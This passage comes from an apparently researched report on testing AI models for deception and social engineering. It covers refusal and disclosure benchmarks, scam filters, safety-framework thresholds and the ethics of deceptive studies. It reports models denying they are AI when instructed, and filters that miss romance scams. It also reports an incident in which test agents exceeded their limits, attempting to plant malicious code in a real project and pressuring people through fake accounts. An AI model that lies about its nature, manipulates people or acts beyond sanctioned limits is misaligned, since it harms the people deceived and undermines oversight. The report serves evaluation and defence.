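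Delays in human studies are harder to avoid. Zhan and colleagues ran five pilot studies with 130 people before their main experiment, and studies that involve deception also need ethical review. Developers release new models in the meantime. The newest OpenAI model in the June 2026 comparison with expert persuaders was GPT-5.4, and by November the advice study was using ChatGPT-5.5. An automated test can compare the two models under the same conditions in a few days.

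If an old model deceived many people, its successors can probably do so too, provided they accept the task. But if it failed, that result is much less reassuring once a more capable model appears. Testers with a limited budget could therefore run automated tests on every new model and save human trials for those that score well above the last model they tested on people. Some human trials should also include low-scoring models, to check that the automated tests aren't missing dangerous ones.

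## Refusals, filters and the use of results in release decisions

The success rates in the earlier sections all come from conversations in which the model had accepted its hidden objective. But a model can be used for social engineering only if its safeguards also fail to stop someone who tries. If a model succeeds in 40% of these conversations but refuses nine out of ten requests to take on the task, an operator who asks once has a 4% chance of success. If each request is independent, an operator who asks ten times has a 65% chance that the model accepts at least once, and may then reuse the same set-up for thousands of conversations. A low success rate and a high refusal rate therefore provide different kinds of reassurance, and a tester should report them separately.

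Testers can check whether the model refuses the task, whether it admits to being an AI when someone sincerely asks, and whether a filter flags the conversation.

### Refusing the task

A refusal test gives a model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for its most capable models, mentions the refusal rate as evidence that safeguards work, but only together with resistance to *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safety training.

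Refusals are least useful when the request looks innocent. A novelist, a companionship app and a fraudster might all ask a model to befriend someone, and Gressel and colleagues note that scammers can use requests of that kind to carry out romance scams. A model that declined them all would be useless to the novelist, so a refusal test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This result gives little reassurance about covert questioning, because the responses it involves are rarely overtly harmful.

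In the studies with human participants, refusals did not stop the researchers from running their experiments. Gressel and colleagues give no refusal rate, so their results can't show how much effort a less skilled operator would need. Refusals matter even less for models that anyone can download, such as those in the King's College experiment, because an operator can retrain them not to refuse.

### Admitting to being an AI

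Gressel and colleagues tested whether models would admit to being an AI when given the instructions from the week-long messaging study, which told them to pose as a person. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions, 20 times each. Some questions were as simple as "Are you a bot?", while others appealed to the model's ethics. The models did not admit it in any of the 300 replies. One participant in the messaging study had asked the model a similar question and believed its story about typing between work projects.

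The team reported these results to the developers in August 2025, so the models tested are now well over a year old. The results cover only cases where an operator told the models to lie. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests newer models without such an instruction. The researchers asked people in 49 countries to imagine suspecting that their conversation partner was an AI, and collected 3,152 written and spoken responses. They then put the direct questions from these responses to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Another model judged whether each reply clearly disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

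The disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86%, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o. Some developers have evidently made progress, but it is easy to undo. The team took the three best text models and the three best speech models and added a single sentence telling them not to reveal that they were AIs. Their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%, and Opus 4.6, which had disclosed almost 90% of the time when it had no role to play, fell below 5%. (Evasive answers don't count as disclosure, so the other 95% were not all lies.)

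Models can also fail to disclose that they are AIs when nobody has told them to hide it. *RealityTest* found lower disclosure rates in scenarios involving scams and other deception than in customer service, although the role descriptions did not mention disclosure. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models without a professional role said they were AIs in more than 99% of replies to questions about their expertise, compared with 36.2% when they played professionals such as neurosurgeons. The second study is a weaker test of honesty because it did not ask the models directly whether they were AIs.

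In *RealityTest*, the exact wording of the question explained 26% of the variation, compared with 18% for the choice of text model. A test with only five questions, like Gressel and colleagues', could therefore give a misleading disclosure rate for a model that sometimes discloses. This is less of a problem for their finding of zero disclosure, because *RealityTest* also found very low rates under similar instructions.

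Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked directly whether the other party was an AI, and 37% did not clearly probe for an AI at all. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real person. A safeguard that depends on people asking is therefore less effective against romance scams.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make the model itself disclose that it is an AI when asked, either through training or through a classifier that recognises the question and intervenes. They reason that an operator can remove a label from a chat window but can't easily remove a behaviour from a model that runs on the developer's computers. Under their proposal, a companion chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?"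 This would allow role-play while giving people a dependable way to check.

Even if models always disclosed that they were AI, this would only prevent them from impersonating humans. Participants in the King's College and Tsinghua experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know its objective. None of these disclosure tests required a model to reveal its objective.

### Filters that check each message

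A filter is a separate program that looks for harmful content in what users and models write. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Ethical rules prevented them from sending real victims' messages to these services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on romance scams reviewed 40% of these dialogues. The team also generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

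| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary gives the detection rate for romance scams as 0.0%, although OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 dialogues. The researchers read the flagged messages and judged every flag to be a mistake. For example, the filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A reviewer who saw only that message would probably dismiss the warning, so counting it as a detection would be too generous.

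The length of the dialogues may explain many of these flags. A romance-scam dialogue had roughly 280 turns. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,350 would flag at least one turn in about 19% of dialogues that long. A tester who counts a conversation as flagged after a single warning should therefore compare it with harmless conversations of the same length.

Llama Guard's results are the most informative because it missed the romance scams but detected other scams. Tax scams contain threats and urgent demands for money, whereas the romance dialogues covered only the stages in which the scammer makes contact and builds trust. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language and missed every kind of scam, so their failure shows little about romance scams specifically. None of these results shows whether a company's own investigators would notice an operator, because investigators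 can also see how many accounts someone runs and how many people receive nearly the same messages.

A stricter filter would not solve the problem. A question about someone's workplace canteen is harmful only if the speaker is collecting information for a harmful purpose, and a filter that blocked such questions would interrupt many ordinary conversations.

### Reading the whole conversation

A detector that reads the whole conversation can pick up that a recruiter has asked for a date of birth, then a home address, then an identity number. Ai and colleagues built such a detector, ConvoSentinel, in 2024 and tested it on their simulated LinkedIn approaches. A small model first marks the messages that ask for sensitive information. A second model compares each marked message and the lines around it with similar passages from conversations that people have labelled, and assesses whether the request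 is likely to be malicious. A final model reads the full conversation with these notes and classifies it as malicious or not.

The team reports its results as F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed attacks)

ConvoSentinel's overall F1, the average of the scores for malicious and benign conversations, was 0.80 with GPT-4 Turbo as the final model. GPT-4 Turbo reading the conversation by itself scored 0.75, or 0.78 with two labelled examples. F1 doesn't show the false-alarm rate directly, but the test had 191 malicious and 169 benign conversations, which makes it possible to work out approximate rates from the published scores:

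| Detector | Malicious conversations caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | about 54% | 0% to 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with two examples | about 69% | about 12% |
| ConvoSentinel | about 80% | about 20% |

Because the scores are rounded, ConvoSentinel's false-alarm rate could be from 14% to 26%, but much of its advantage evidently comes from flagging more conversations, both attacks and harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common attacks are. If one conversation in 1,000 on a platform were an attack, then in a million conversations ConvoSentinel would catch about 800 of the 1,000 attacks and, at a 20% false-alarm rate, raise about 200,000 false alarms. Only about one warning in 250 would be right. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

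The detector ConvoSentinel would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary chats than it did in testing, because the benign test conversations included recruiters and journalists with legitimate reasons to ask for personal details. Newer models might also do better. But text alone limits how well any detector can judge intent. Three people who labelled 400 of these conversations as malicious or benign agreed only moderately well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63).

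Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns that develop over weeks, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. They haven't tested this approach. It could miss scams in which a senior scammer takes over to ask for the money without using the model, because the company that runs the model would never see the talk of investments.

### OpenAI's change of policy

Developers use *frontier safety frameworks* to decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model and how to respond to the results. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other such weapons, and model autonomy, but OpenAI removed it from the list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and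 either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The announcement doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails to meet. Fraud by chatbot is clearly plausible, but fraud is not new, and a romance scam takes weeks. However, victims rarely get their money back, so the harm is irremediable in the ordinary sense.

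Fortune (2025) reported that the removal drew criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a different complaint, that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. This is relevant here because further training made the small model Qwen3-8B a much more generous target, and it might make another model a better deceiver.

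Harmful manipulation has since returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It divides each of the other three into tiers of capability but sets none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

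The EU code therefore brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment, but not as a risk that could hold up a release. OpenAI's definition also fits social engineering poorly, because its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, but that total came from many separate thefts.

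### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the April 2026 version of the framework, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company can then release the model to the public only after an internal review accepts a written case that its safeguards are adequate. A separate alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold.

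The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. In April 2026 it introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but it set none for manipulation. A model that made ordinary fraud much cheaper might therefore never reach a level that required action. The framework also allows the company to consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since one more such model would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

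In November 2025, Google DeepMind published results from a test of Gemini 3 Pro with 610 participants. The test compared the model with information cards, as the company's nine studies of manipulation had, and measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative language more often. The company concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold, but did not state in its written account what result would have triggered an alert.

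The study didn't test whether Gemini 3 Pro could obtain a private fact, so it is weak evidence about elicitation. When OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a risk, it used a word game and a payment game that came closer to social engineering, but their targets were simulated. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, one of its three dual-use risks along with weapons and cyberattacks. Because developers choose their own measures, a reader can't use these reports to rank models by how well they deceive people.

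### Whether to have a formal threshold

The main argument for a threshold is that it commits a company before the result is known. Without a threshold, the company can always find reasons to release a model that is ready for sale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's removal of persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He also argued, mainly about AI systems that act autonomously, that a company can't protect itself by defending only against the attacks it can describe in detail. His point also applies to social engineering, since a test can show a growing ability to deceive people before anyone knows what kind of fraud it will be used for.

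One argument against a threshold is that a limit on the success rate could be badly wrong, because the rate depends heavily on how the testers set up the test and is a poor measure of total harm. Another is that manipulation does harm slowly enough to give society some time to respond. Google DeepMind cites this slower pace and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to require very costly security for models that reach its manipulation threshold.

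Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, lets investigators study what criminals actually do instead of guessing from how volunteers behave. But it works only if the company runs the model and can recognise misuse, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did not recognise it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can neither watch their conversations nor withdraw it, so the case for testing before release is much stronger for downloadable models.

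Developers could avoid some of the measurement problems by basing the threshold on a comparison. For example, a model might reach the threshold if, with its safeguards on, it did as well as briefly trained people in a blinded trial. Judging by the week-long messaging study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may already have done this in early 2025. A threshold at that level would come too late to give warning, but it could still require a developer to show that its safeguards make the model harder to use for fraud.

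## Consent, deception and harm in the evaluations themselves

Researchers have to deceive their volunteers to test, in a blinded trial, whether a model deceives people as well as a trained person does. If they tell a volunteer that a cooking chatbot will try to find out where she works, she will be wary even of questions about lunch, and her behaviour will reveal little about how an unsuspecting user would respond. If they don't tell her, she hasn't consented to what they are measuring.

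### The rules on deceiving participants

Research ethics allows some deception, under conditions. A US national commission wrote the *Belmont Report* (1979) after the Tuskegee syphilis study became public, and American rules for research on people still rest on it. Researchers may leave participants partly uninformed only if:

- withholding the information is truly necessary for the goals of the research
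- the participants face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal
- the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing participants, where appropriate, and for giving them the results.

Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully, and they may never hide a risk to get people to take part. They may withhold information when disclosing it would invalidate the study, but not when it would merely inconvenience them.

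The American Psychological Association's ethics code covers active deception in Standard 8.07. Its conditions are that:

- the study has significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value
- no effective alternative without deception is feasible
- psychologists don't deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress
- they explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part, and at the latest when data collection ends
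- participants can withdraw their data.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Menlo Report* (2012) adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It adds a principle of respect for law and the public interest, and recommends that researchers consider people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects.

Researchers testing social engineering can usually show easily that deception is necessary, but they have more difficulty showing that the risk is minimal, because a more realistic test more closely resembles real fraud.

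### Three ways of limiting the deception

Three of the experiments with human targets dealt with this conflict differently:

| Study | What participants didn't know | Main protection | Realism given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The chatbot might have a hidden objective | Debriefing, withdrawal and storage on university machines | Commercial models |
| Gressel and colleagues | One partner was a language model, and both had a plan for winning trust | Screening, monitoring and rules for stopping | Romance, financial loss and months of contact |
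| Figueiredo and colleagues | The callers were machines, and one wanted a secret | Invented data and a fictional role | Real secrets and real consequences |

Zhan and colleagues used *incomplete disclosure* in the King's College experiment, meaning they did not tell participants the study's full purpose at first. After the questionnaire, they explained the purpose and why they had concealed it, and participants could withdraw themselves and their data without penalty.

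The team calls this a very mild form of deception. That description fits the information sheet better than some of the conversations, because the reciprocal chatbots were instructed to assure users of confidentiality while they collected personal details for the researchers to analyse.

Apparently nobody who finished the study withdrew their data. Exclusions for failed checks and too little interaction account for the whole difference between the 600 people who finished and the final 502, though the team may have left any withdrawals out of the 600. The apparent lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that participants didn't feel wronged, because people who do paid tasks online may just move on to the next one. Participants were also offered the chance to withdraw immediately after the chat, before they had much time to regret what they had said.

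Because the explanation came at the end of the survey, anyone who left early could have missed it. Some participants in the pilot studies left after several rounds of chatting, and the team added pop-up reminders to return to the survey. Researchers could reach people who leave early more reliably by sending the explanation through the recruitment platform to everyone who had opened the chatbot.

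To keep the conversations away from outside companies, the team ran every model on the university's own computers and encrypted the data. It therefore couldn't test a commercial model such as GPT-4 on people. Instead, the team compared the chosen models' replies with GPT-4's, using invented user messages, and found them very similar. This suggests that a commercial model would write much the same things, though people might react differently to a brand they know.

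### A week of deception with monitoring

Gressel and colleagues had to justify more, because they deceived participants by telling them that both of their messaging partners were people. The ethics board approved the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, telling participants the truth beforehand would have invalidated the study, no alternative without deception was feasible, and participants would be debriefed immediately and given the option to delete their data.

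The comparison with everyday messaging is the weakest of these arguments for minimal risk. People talk online to strangers whose identity they can't check, but few of those strangers follow a plan based on fraudsters' playbooks. One day's plan had the partner claim to be ill to arouse the participant's sympathy. The stronger argument is that the deception ended with a harmless app and an explanation.

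The team screened volunteers for severe distress before the study. During the week, software searched messages in both directions for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both conversations and led to a phone call the same day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have ended them immediately and led to a referral to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a high-risk case before the study began. No alerts occurred, and the team recorded no distress or other adverse events. But with only 32 people enrolled, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 9%.

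The protections had some gaps. The team lists a ban on links among its safeguards, but the app request on the last day included a shortened link. Participants also had to agree not to discuss the study with anyone until everyone had finished. This kept them from sharing information with each other, but it also discouraged them from talking to a friend who might have noticed something odd or offered support. Fraudsters isolate their victims for similar reasons, so the rule probably made the test more realistic but slightly less safe.

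The model's denials are harder to reconcile with the Belmont Report. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and one participant asked whether their partner was using AI to reply. On a strict reading, this was a direct question about the research, and the answer was a lie. On a more lenient reading, the duty to answer truthfully applies to the researchers and not to someone playing a role. Researchers can satisfy both readings by giving participants a separate contact who always answers honestly, and excluding from the analysis anyone who learns the truth. Gressel and colleagues provided a contact for questions, but they don't describe what that contact would have told someone who asked about AI.

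The team limited the study to seven days partly to reduce the risk of emotional attachment. Longer studies would be more informative, but the longer they ran, the harder it would be to argue that they involved only minimal risk.

### Playing a part

Role-play avoids the most serious danger, because the participant has nothing real to lose. In the phone study, Figueiredo and colleagues also recruited only people who had agreed to be deceived at some point, without knowing when or how. This general consent is a good compromise, and it reduces realism much less than the invented company does.

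Using invented secrets also doesn't remove the need for data protection, because a person's voice is personal data even when the password they read out is fictional. The team collected participants' names and phone numbers, and several companies carried the calls, transcribed the speech and wrote the replies. Before the calls, participants had to accept an information page that the team wrote to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

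The team then *hashed* the names and numbers, replacing each with a code calculated from it, and says that nobody could reconstruct the originals. That claim is too strong for phone numbers unless the calculation also used a secret key. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them all with a common method within minutes and look for a match. Deleting the numbers when the study ends is safer.

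The messaging study had a different problem. The GDPR normally requires researchers to tell people who will receive their data, or at least what kind of recipient. Gressel and colleagues' participants agreed to let the researchers record and analyze their chats. But Anthropic's model wrote one partner's messages, and naming Anthropic as a recipient would have revealed the deception. A phrase such as "outside software providers" would be accurate but tell participants very little. Running the model on the researchers' own computers, as Zhan and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

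### Whether debriefing undoes the harm

Debriefing corrects a false belief, but it may not remove the feelings it produced. At the end of the messaging study, participants read that one partner had been an AI built to win their trust, guessed which one, and then got the answer in a second message. One participant, who had come to imagine the partner as a homesick programmer, wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

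The comment could express amusement, grief or something in between, and one survey isn't enough to tell which. Any sense of loss would begin at the debriefing, after the week of monitoring had ended, so the absence of distress during the study is weak evidence about how participants felt afterwards. Researchers would need to contact them again after a week and after a month to ask whether they were less willing to trust people online. Some extra caution might help them, but a lonely person who stopped talking to strangers altogether would be worse off.

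The survey also included a question about whether knowing that a partner was an AI would have changed participants' responses. This is close to asking whether they would have consented to the same conversations, but the answers aren't in the paper's results section. All ten people who withdrew did so before the study ended, and the analysis includes the other 22, so apparently nobody deleted their data after learning the truth. As with the King's College participants, this may reflect acceptance or a lack of effort.

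The printed debriefing was also incomplete. It doesn't mention the option to delete data, although participants may have learned of it elsewhere. Both the AI and the human partner had followed a plan to win trust, but the debriefing describes only the AI as designed to build trust and the human only as a member of the research team. A participant who felt cheated by the AI might have taken comfort in the human partner's friendship, wrongly believing it was genuine.

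Debriefing works better when participants were misled about a task than when they formed a relationship. A participant in the phone study who learns that the company was fictional does not lose a friend. After a week of friendship, a thorough debriefing would cover everything that was false about both partners, include a conversation with a person, and reach people who had left early.

### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

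Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the loss of realism by not telling participants about the experiment. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they tested whether a language model could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

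The Decoder reported that, over about four months, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the mark that members award to a comment that has changed their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate AI read users' posting histories to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told that AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

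Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They argued that members of the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They admitted and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but considered their research question important enough to justify it.

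Part of this defence is reasonable. Members who knew which comments came from an AI would have judged them differently, and a forum where people want to debate is a more natural setting than a paid survey. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without telling individual members, even if a refusal was likely. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators write that the researchers never contacted them beforehand, and that they would have refused if asked.

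The moderators told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers who approach them first. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that they also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on its members. A test on old posts can't fully replace a live experiment, because it can't show whether an AI changes the minds of the people who wrote them. The researchers could instead have recruited volunteers for their own debate forum and obtained general consent to deception, as in the phone study.

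The claim that the comments were harmless is also weak, because the team could check what a comment contained but not who would read it or what they had been through. A survivor of rape might have confided in an account that falsely claimed the same experience. Gressel and colleagues screened their volunteers for distress and watched their conversations, while the Zurich accounts could reply to anyone on the forum.

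Some of the harm was to whole groups rather than individual readers. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argues in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments in the public interest* (2025) that the researchers wronged the marginalised groups whose members the AI impersonated, and that they wronged other scientists by damaging public trust in research. Consent forms alone can't protect a community or a profession, so researchers have good reason to consult the people who run a forum.

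The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the study went further.

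The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process that would involve online communities before experiments begin. By late May 2025, the researchers had apologised and said they would not publish their results, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

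### An evaluation that reached strangers

The Zurich researchers chose to experiment on people who hadn't consented. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally experimented on people in a test that was supposed to involve none. Its agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

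In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A student who had warned him about the code then argued with two accounts, both run by the agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student didn't know the accounts were run by an AI, and that he began to doubt his conclusions before he confirmed them by testing the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but both men spent time defending themselves without knowing they were part of an experiment.

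Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other 9 of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, so it took such actions in about one in five. This rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs weren't independent, as some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

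AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and they had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The mistake in the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

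Nobody monitored the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alarm exposed it on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, calls the experiment reasonable practice and supports AISI's decision to disclose the incident, but agrees that monitoring should have been running. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to describing an AI as "going rogue" because this obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible.

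AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and will require a specific justification for internet access. Its testers will check that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and will assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. AISI is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR. It informed GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and the people the agent had contacted. This was a form of debriefing, but none of them had been given the chance to refuse.

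The incident suggests that any test of a capable agent with internet access should have some ethical review of the kind used for psychology experiments, even a hacking test with no participants, which would not ordinarily need it. The risk is more direct in a test of social engineering, where the agent's task is to influence somebody. An agent with an email account might contact a volunteer's colleague or sister. The software should therefore block messages to anyone who hasn't enrolled, rather than rely on an instruction to the agent to leave them alone.

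### People whom participants talk about

Even a model that can write only to volunteers will collect information about other people. One participant in the King's College experiment, while discussing relationships with siblings, told the chatbot the siblings' names, addresses and occupations. The siblings didn't know the conversation existed, so only the participant could later withdraw it.

It would rarely be practical to ask for consent from the people a participant mentions, and contacting them would reveal that the participant had talked about them. Researchers can instead collect and keep less data. If the hidden objective is to learn the participant's own employer, they can delete details about relatives before anyone reads the transcripts. Once they have checked the judge's accuracy, they can also store a count of disclosures in place of the conversations. Deleting the conversations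 makes later reanalysis harder, so researchers have to decide in advance how long they need the full text.

Experiments with planted secrets reduce the risk that participants will reveal real personal information, but don't eliminate it. People who exchange friendly messages for a week will talk about their families, whatever the experiment's objective is.

### Vulnerable participants and staff who deceive

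Ethical researchers try not to deceive anyone who might be badly hurt, and Gressel and colleagues were clearly right to screen participants for severe distress. But fraudsters look for lonely and trusting people, and the screening may have removed some of the people a real scam would harm most.

The Belmont principle of justice covers both the burdens and the benefits of research. Researchers shouldn't place the burdens on people who are easy to exploit, but people who are left out may miss benefits such as warnings that work for them. Deceiving isolated people for a week to measure their susceptibility would be hard to defend when researchers could learn much of the same from people fraudsters have already deceived.

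Interviews can show how a scam affected someone without repeating it, though they can't measure its success rate. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims as well as the insiders. They included only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part, made no audio or video recordings, and worked with organisations that support trafficking survivors. Researchers could also test warnings and safeguards openly with vulnerable people, since that doesn't require deceiving them.

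The people who play the deceiver also need protection. In the messaging experiment, the university staff who acted as human partners had to win the trust of people who believed the friendship was real, then use that trust to make a request. According to the paper, members of the research team were offered regular check-ins, access to mental health support and the right to step back without penalty. The paper doesn't make clear whether the staff could have refused the assignment at the start. Saying no is harder for an employee than for a volunteer with no working relationship to the researchers.

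Using a model as the deceiver would spare staff from deceiving participants, but the study needs human partners for comparison. Researchers can reduce the burden by giving each staff member only a few conversations. They should debrief the staff too, especially if participants have confided in them.

### What to publish

The three teams made different decisions about their materials:

| Study | Released | Withheld |
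|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Instructions for every chatbot, analysis scripts and questionnaires | Participants' conversations |
| Gressel and colleagues | Synthetic scam dialogues and the code for testing filters | The agent's code and instructions, interview transcripts and the scam playbook |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | A description of the system, with its general instructions, in the paper | The system's code, except to researchers case by case |

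Openness about methods lets other researchers repeat an experiment and find its mistakes. For example, readers who can see the instructions given to a "direct" chatbot can judge whether it used no psychological pressure. Developers and the public also need to know about the danger. Gressel and colleagues told the major developers about their findings a year before the paper appeared at a conference, which gave the companies time to respond.

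The argument for withholding working materials is that they could help a fraudster, and it is stronger when the materials are harder to recreate. Zhan and colleagues stress how simple their instructions were, so keeping them secret would have delayed an attacker only a little, though copying them does save an attacker the work of five pilot studies. Gressel and colleagues' agent, which kept a memory of earlier days and imitated human timing, took much more engineering, so they were right to withhold its code and offer access to verified researchers under ethical review. Both studies that withheld their code still printed some of the instructions that made their systems work.

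Conversations also need protection because they can identify participants even after anonymisation. Zhan and colleagues' participants had agreed to let the team share anonymised transcripts, and the team tried to prepare them. It could replace an address with a placeholder, but not the combination of dates, jobs and events that would let someone find a person on LinkedIn, so it decided not to release any conversations. As a result, nobody else can check how many of the disclosures were false or how serious they were. An outside researcher could still send a new automated judge to the university, which would run it on the transcripts and return only the totals.

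The Zurich experiment also raises the question of whether researchers should publish results they obtained unethically. The moderators asked the university to block publication, partly to avoid rewarding the intrusion. The university at first replied that the insights were important, the risks minimal and suppression disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish. Their decision removes an incentive for others to run similar experiments, but it also means that forum members were subjected to a study that will never go through peer review. The findings still became public, because the team had already shared a preliminary write-up, and Retraction Watch linked to a saved copy after the original disappeared.
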